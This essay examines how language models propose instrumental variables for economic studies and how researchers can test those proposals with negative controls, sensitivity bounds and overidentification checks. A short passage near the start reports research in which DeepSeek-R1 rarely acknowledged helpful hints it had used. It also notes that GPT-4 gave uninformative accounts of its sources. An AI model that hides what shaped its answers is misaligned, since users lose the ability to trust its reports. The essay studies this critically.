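Han tested whether GPT-4 was discovering instruments or remembering them, partly by asking it. After direct requests for instrumental variables, GPT-4 cited well-known papers, but after the role-play prompts it said it "didn't have specific sources". When Han pressed it for sources in the education setting, it cited research on how students make decisions.

GPT-4's reply that it had no sources doesn't show that role-play stops it from recalling the literature. GPT-4 keeps no record of which training texts influenced which answer, so it can't look up where "distance to college" came from. Instead, it generates a reply based on the conversation so far. When the conversation has been about instrumental variables, the obvious reply to a question about sources is a list of papers, but when GPT-4 has been playing a high school graduate, the obvious reply is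 that there weren't any. It could have given both replies whether or not it had drawn on the literature. The citations after the direct prompts don't show where those instruments came from either, since GPT-4 could have found papers to match them afterwards.

The lists give some reason to suspect that GPT-4 recalled published instruments. Han marks six of the 33 candidates for college, schooling and fish as exact matches for published ones, including distance to college and the weather. In the fish prompt, GPT-4 plays a dealer at a fish market, a setting close to that of the Fulton study. But the matches don't prove recall, because any fish dealer would know that storms affect prices.

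The hint experiments suggest that a model may be especially unlikely to mention a helpful memory. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. An instrument the model remembers resembles a helpful hint, though it comes from training rather than the prompt.

Han's comparison of prompts is better evidence than GPT-4's statement because it is based on what the model produced. With GPT-4o, role-play yielded far fewer established instruments than direct requests did. A more direct check would be to take a model with published training data, such as AI2's OLMo, and search that data for each instrument it proposes. Finding one wouldn't prove that the model had recalled it, but a thorough search that found nothing would make recall much less likely. Han argues that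 the method is useful even if some memorization occurs, as long as researchers recognise some of the candidates as new. That is reasonable for a list of ideas, but memorization matters more when a researcher treats GPT-4's approval of a familiar instrument as an independent opinion.

### Whether readers can tell

Readers have to notice when a model's explanation is unfaithful or unsound. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports a test in which 80 participants had to identify which parts of a model's written reasoning causally depended on which others. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and none of them reached 50 percent. Even when a large majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40 percent of the time.

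Readers could fail that task, which concerns faithfulness, and still recognise a bad argument. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people react to reasoning with deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. They also tended to accept reasoning with missing steps, apparently because they assumed the steps were too obvious to state. An economist who already likes an instrument may accept GPT-4's incomplete reasons in the same way.

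Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They showed five groups of 25 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for judging correctly. In the table below, the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the shares of all answers and of correct answers that each group accepted, both of which the study reports.

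| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 53% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 57% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Compared with no explanation, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 3. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of that 3-point difference is about 7 points. The study measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group that saw no explanation.

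The clearer result is that no explanation helped much. The best groups were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Every group accepted more than half of the wrong answers, except the one that saw arguments on both sides. Seeing both sides may help people reject wrong answers, but the drop in acceptance from 54 to 47 percent is about one standard error.

Palod and colleagues chose participants who could follow the explanations but couldn't solve the problems. An economist would be better than those participants at spotting a flaw that theory can reveal, such as a regional unemployment rate that affects earnings directly. But when validity depends on whether a particular market's customers stay home in a storm, an economist who has never studied that market is in much the same position as the participants.

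## What data can say about a stated reason

An economist who has never visited a market can use data to check some of a model's reasons, but not others. In Han's study, GPT-4 defended the weather as an instrument for the price of fish by writing that market conditions don't influence the weather. That is true, but sales records can't make it more or less convincing. "Storms don't keep buyers at home" is a better reason because a researcher can test it by checking whether other businesses with the same customers are as busy on stormy mornings as on calm ones.

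### Why holding the price fixed doesn't work

Regressing quantity on both price and storms is the wrong way to test whether storms affect sales only through the price. A researcher might try it, and accept the instrument if the coefficient on storms is close to zero, because storms that affect sales only through the price seemingly shouldn't matter among days with the same price.

Suppose whiting costs 60 cents on an ordinary calm morning. A storm adds 40 cents to the price, and so does a restaurant with a banquet to cater. Storms and banquets are unrelated, and storms don't affect buyers directly, so storms are a valid instrument. Every morning when whiting costs a dollar had either a storm or a banquet, but not both, and the dealer sells more fish on the banquet mornings. At a fixed price, storms therefore predict lower sales, so the test rejects them even though they are a valid instrument.

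Price is a collider, a variable that two separate causes both affect. Holding price fixed links the causes, because anyone who knows the price was a dollar and the sea was calm can infer that demand was strong.

A bad instrument can also pass the test. Suppose a banquet adds 1,000 pounds to the amount buyers want at any given price, and a storm does the same because restaurants stock up for the days ahead. Sales are then equal on stormy and calm mornings when the price is a dollar, so storms pass the test even though they affect demand directly.

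Sheth and colleagues warn that hidden confounders can break this independence even when exclusion holds. But they also write that the independence follows from exclusion if the instrument and the outcome have no hidden common cause, and that condition isn't enough. In the first example, storms and fish sales have no common cause, but the independence fails because price and sales have one. Researchers usually use an instrument because a hidden cause affects both treatment and outcome, so the test is unreliable in the cases where they would want it.

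It is safer to check whether the instrument still predicts the outcome where it barely affects the treatment, as Sarsons did with Indian districts downstream of dams.

### Outcomes the instrument shouldn't predict

Another option is to test whether the instrument predicts a negative control outcome, a recorded variable that reflects the suspected hidden cause and has no other connection with the instrument. If it does, that is evidence against the instrument's exogeneity. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2023) set out the theory of such tests in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*.

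At the fish market, the control could be sales at a coffee stand that serves the same buyers. If storms keep buyers at home, the stand sells less coffee on stormy mornings. Chicken sales would be a bad control because storms raise the price of fish and some buyers switch to chicken, so chicken sales would change with storms even if storms were a valid instrument. Danieli and colleagues describe a similar mistake in some studies of air pollution, which use hospital admissions for non-respiratory illness as a control. Pollution affects those admissions too, because respiratory patients crowd the hospitals.

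A better example comes from Martin and Yurukoglu's study of whether watching Fox News makes people vote Republican. Their instrument is the channel's position in the local cable line-up, since more people watch channels with low numbers. But cable companies may have given Fox News a low number in towns that were already conservative. If so, channel position should also predict the Republican vote in the earlier 1996 election, and they found no evidence that it did.

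The test can also use a substitute for the instrument. Nunn and Qian studied how food aid affects conflict in the countries that receive it, using American wheat production as an instrument for the aid. Weather affects the wheat harvest and might also affect conflict. Oranges depend on similar weather, but the United States doesn't send them as food aid, so the orange harvest shouldn't predict conflict once wheat production is held fixed.

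That last condition is easy to forget. Good years for oranges tend to be good years for wheat, and good wheat years lead to more aid, so oranges can predict conflict even if wheat is a valid instrument. In a survey of highly cited articles, Danieli and colleagues found that only 24 percent of the articles reporting this kind of test had controlled for the original instrument. A model that has learned from such articles may well leave out the control too, so a researcher should check that the code includes it.

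Rashidi, Connelly and Fiorentini (2026), in *The Emergency-Care Consequences of Disrupted Prevention*, used negative controls in a study of mammograms. Women aged 50 to 69 in eight European countries reported in 2022 whether they had had a mammogram in the past two years. The instrument is how strict their country's COVID-19 restrictions were in the month when those two years began. The main estimate is that, among women whose screening depended on the restrictions, mammograms lowered the chance of an emergency hospital stay by 6 percentage points (standard error 2.8).

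One objection is that restrictions disrupted many other kinds of care. To test this, Rashidi and colleagues studied 1,493 women aged 70 and over, who were too old for the organised screening programmes. The instrument had almost no relationship with mammograms in this group, so any link between it and the women's health care would point to another route. The instrument did not predict emergency stays, dental visits or flu vaccinations, with a joint p-value of 0.594, or 0.825 by a method better suited to so few countries. The researchers treat this as support for the design rather than proof, since other routes might not show up in these three outcomes.

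There seems to be a problem that these controls don't reveal. Within a country, all the women lived through the same restrictions, whichever month they were interviewed. A later interview only moves the start of the two-year period. The analysis already removes average differences between countries, so the remaining differences are mostly in which mammograms the survey counted, not in which ones women had. Changing which mammograms are counted can't prevent hospital stays. A reader can notice this problem by thinking through the design, but not from the p-value.

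Rashidi and colleagues also calculate that breast cancer would account for only about 6 percent of their estimate, even if it caused a tenth of all emergency stays. They therefore interpret the result as the effect of losing a whole system of preventive care, of which mammograms are the visible part. This interpretation makes exclusion easier to defend, because some of the rival routes now count as part of the treatment, but it also changes the question from mammograms to preventive care as a whole.

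### Allowing for a small direct effect

Sometimes a rival route clearly exists and the question is whether it is large enough to matter. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, present methods for this case. Add a direct effect of the instrument, γ, to the fish model:

Y = βD + γZ + u

Exclusion requires γ to be zero. If the instrument raises the treatment by π, and is unrelated to u, then in large samples

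β = estimate − γ/π.

A researcher who can't defend γ = 0 can try a range of values instead. At Fulton, a storm raised log price by 0.34, and the estimate was −1.08, with a standard error of 0.46. Suppose that conversations with buyers suggest a storm cuts demand by between 0 and 10 percent.

| Assumed direct effect of a storm on demand | Estimated price effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
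| None | −1.08 | −1.98 to −0.18 |
| 5% less demand | −0.93 | −1.83 to −0.03 |
| 10% less demand | −0.79 | −1.69 to 0.12 |

The price effect then lies between −1.08 and −0.79 before allowing for sampling noise. One of Conley and colleagues' methods combines the confidence intervals for every value in the range, giving an interval from −1.98 to 0.12. The finding that higher prices reduce sales therefore holds with a direct effect of 5 percent but not 10 percent, and the cutoff is about 6 percent.

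The rationale must therefore show that storms reduce demand by less than 6 percent. A dealer could give a useful opinion on that, but the data can't confirm the limit, so a model that proposes one should explain where it comes from.

Conley and colleagues tried their methods on retirement saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling. In two of the three cases, the results stayed informative even after they relaxed exclusion. Matta and a co-author wrote a command for the statistics program Stata that calculates such bounds. The formula above assumes that price affects every buyer in the same way. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) drops that assumption by letting treatment effects differ freely from person to person. The paper applies its method to how moviegoers influence each other,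 with weather as the doubtful instrument.

### When two instruments agree

With more than one instrument, a researcher can compare the estimates, as overidentification tests do. If storms and fuel costs are both valid instruments for the price of fish, and buyers respond to price in the same way on all days, the two estimates should differ only by sampling noise. If the storm estimate is −1.1 and the fuel-cost estimate is −3.0, both precise, at least one instrument is probably invalid, though the test can't show which. Han lists this as a benefit of searching with a language model, because a longer list of candidate instruments makes such tests possible.

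The test often has little power. If both estimates were as noisy as the one for storms at Fulton, and their errors were unrelated, they would have to differ by about 1.3, as demand slopes of −0.5 and −1.8 do, for the difference to be statistically significant.

Sheth and colleagues built a related measure into IV Co-Scientist, their system of proposers and critics. They took two instruments the system had accepted, calculated the gap between the resulting estimates, and divided it by the gap for two variables drawn at random from the same international database. A ratio below 1 means the estimates from the proposed instruments were closer together than those from the random ones. Across five models and five questions, the ratios ranged from about 0.51 to 0.58. For GPT-4o, they also compared the result with 2,000 random pairs.

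| Effect under study | Consistency score | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| National income on health | 0.515 | 0.072 |
| Income on carbon emissions | 0.524 | 0.048 |
| Sanitation on child mortality | 0.508 | 0.033 |
| Poverty on cholesterol | 0.532 | 0.051 |
| Female literacy on number of children | 0.518 | 0.061 |

Only two of the five p-values are below 0.05, but all are low, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. They are oddly low, though. If the score divides by the average gap between random pairs and the random estimates follow a bell curve, about a third of random pairs would agree at least this closely. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

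The comparison also favours the model's instruments. Sheth and colleagues don't report requiring the random variables to predict the treatment. A variable that barely predicts the treatment gives very unstable estimates, so estimates from two such variables will usually disagree. A low score may therefore show only that the model's instruments were stronger. Random variables of similar strength would make a fairer baseline.

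Even with a better baseline, agreement wouldn't establish validity. Suppose the true average effect is 1.0 and two instruments share a bias of 0.5. Both give 1.5, so they agree. Two valid instruments can give different estimates because they affect different people. A school-leaving law affects teenagers who would have dropped out, while a nearby college affects those undecided about a degree. If the effect is 0.6 for one group and 1.4 for the other, the estimates differ by 0.8. Dividing each pair's difference by a gap of 1.6 for random variables gives the biased pair a perfect score of 0 and the valid pair a score of 0.5, close to that of GPT-4o's instruments.

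The formula that Sheth and colleagues give for the expected squared gap doesn't support their claim that a low score "implies both low variance and low bias among the instruments". Apart from sampling noise, the formula contains only the difference between the two instruments' biases, so a bias that both share cancels out.

Shared bias is especially likely in comparisons between countries. Suppose that sanitation has no effect on child mortality, and that both reflect a common factor F, which is how rich and well governed a country is. Sanitation is then aF, mortality is bF and some third variable is cF, each with unrelated noise. With the third variable as the instrument, the estimate is bc/ac, or b/a. The c cancels, so every variable that reflects F gives the same wrong answer.

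A model can produce such a set by following one line of thought. When GPT-4o listed instruments for the effect of women's literacy on how many children they have, the accepted ones were the number of female teachers, a higher school-leaving age and the year a girls-only scholarship began. All three are signs of a government that invests in girls. Such a government may also pay for family planning, which would bias all three estimates in the same direction.

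GPT-4's reasons for its college instruments have the same weakness. In the current version of Han's table, the reason given for campus crime, online courses and student housing is, in slightly different words, that the student's own traits don't determine them. If these instruments are related to students' ability, as library size probably is, all three may be invalid for the same reason. Agreement among their estimates would then mostly reflect GPT-4's repeated use of one argument.

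Asking another model may not help. GPT-4o and o3-mini had identical scores on three of the five questions, and Sheth and colleagues attribute this to similar suggestions. QwQ and the small Llama model had identical scores on four.

It is better to choose instruments whose reasons would fail in different ways. Imbens and Rosenbaum argue in *Robust, Accurate Confidence Intervals* (2005) that a replication should repeat the effect without repeating the biases. Their example is the return to education, which economists have estimated using schooling laws, distance to college and comparisons of twins. A law fails as an instrument if the state improved its schools at the same time, and distance fails if ambitious families live near colleges. If both gave the same estimate, they could both be wrong only if their biases happened to match.

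### Checking one rationale: distance to college

GPT-4 justifies using distance from home to college as an instrument by calling it "purely geographical and independent of personal attributes". To check this, a researcher must first name the unobserved causes of earnings that might be related to distance. The obvious ones are ability, ambition, and the quality of the schools a student attended before college.

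The next step is to list ways these could connect distance with earnings. *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model* (Wang, Robins and Richardson, 2016) repeats two that the economist David Card raised when he used the instrument in the 1990s. Places with a college may have better primary and secondary schools, and people who live there may be more motivated to succeed at work. Colleges also tend to be in or near cities, where wages are higher. Carneiro and Heckman pointed out that distance may also change which college a student attends.

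GPT-4's claim that distance is "independent of personal attributes" implies that distance is unrelated to measured ability, which data can test. Carneiro and Heckman found a weak negative correlation between the two, so the claim is doubtful unless the researcher at least controls for family background.

Validity also limits the patterns that can appear in the data. Divide men by whether they grew up near a college, whether they continued their education after high school, and whether they earn more than the median wage. If the instrument is valid, then

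P(no college, high wage | near) + P(no college, low wage | far) ≤ 1.

The first term can't exceed the share of all men who would earn a high wage without college, because living near a college doesn't change that share. Likewise, the second can't exceed the share who would earn a low wage without college. Those two shares add up to 1, so the two terms can't add up to more than 1 if the instrument is valid. If they were 0.60 and 0.55, for example, the instrument would be invalid.

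Wang and colleagues tested this and three similar inequalities on 3,010 men from an American survey. They divided the men into subgroups by work experience, then also by race and region. The table gives the lowest of the four p-values, which must be below 0.0125 for a rejection at the 5 percent level.

| Held fixed | Subgroups | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 24 | 0.010 |
| Experience and race | 47 | 0.132 |
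| Experience, race and region | 819 | 1.000 |

With only experience held fixed, the test rejects the instrument. Men near a college who hadn't continued their education earned high wages too often for a valid instrument, as Card's two objections would predict. But the way experience is measured could also explain the rejection. Researchers who use these data usually calculate experience as age minus years of schooling minus six, so holding experience fixed partly fixes schooling, which is the treatment. That can make a valid instrument look invalid, as with the dollar mornings at the fish market.

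The p-value of 1.000 in the last row is weak support for the instrument. The 819 subgroups average fewer than four men each, so the test could hardly have detected a violation. Wang and colleagues caution that even in a large sample, passing the test would show only that the data are compatible with a valid instrument.

*IV Regressions without Exclusion Restrictions* (2023) also tests for a direct effect of college proximity on wages, by adding proximity to the wage equation. It separates this effect from the effect of schooling by using nonlinear patterns in how the other variables predict schooling. With controls for experience, race, region and living in a metropolitan area, it reports support for using proximity as an instrument. But the method assumes independence, meaning that proximity is unrelated to the unobserved causes of earnings, so it tests only exclusion.

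The researcher should then calculate how much a remaining flaw would matter. Suppose living near a college adds 0.3 years of schooling on average, and the estimated return is 13 percent a year. If better local schools raised wages directly by 2 percent, the true return would be 13 − 2/0.3, or about 6 percent. The result therefore depends on ruling out small differences between places.

After these checks, GPT-4's sentence needs to be replaced with a fuller statement of the assumptions. Among men of the same race and region with similar family backgrounds, those who grew up near a college must have been no more ambitious, and have gone to no better schools, than those who grew up farther away. Living near a college must also have affected their wages only through how much education they got, not through which college they attended or what jobs were nearby. A researcher could check part of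 this with old records of school spending, but would still have to assume that the men were equally ambitious.
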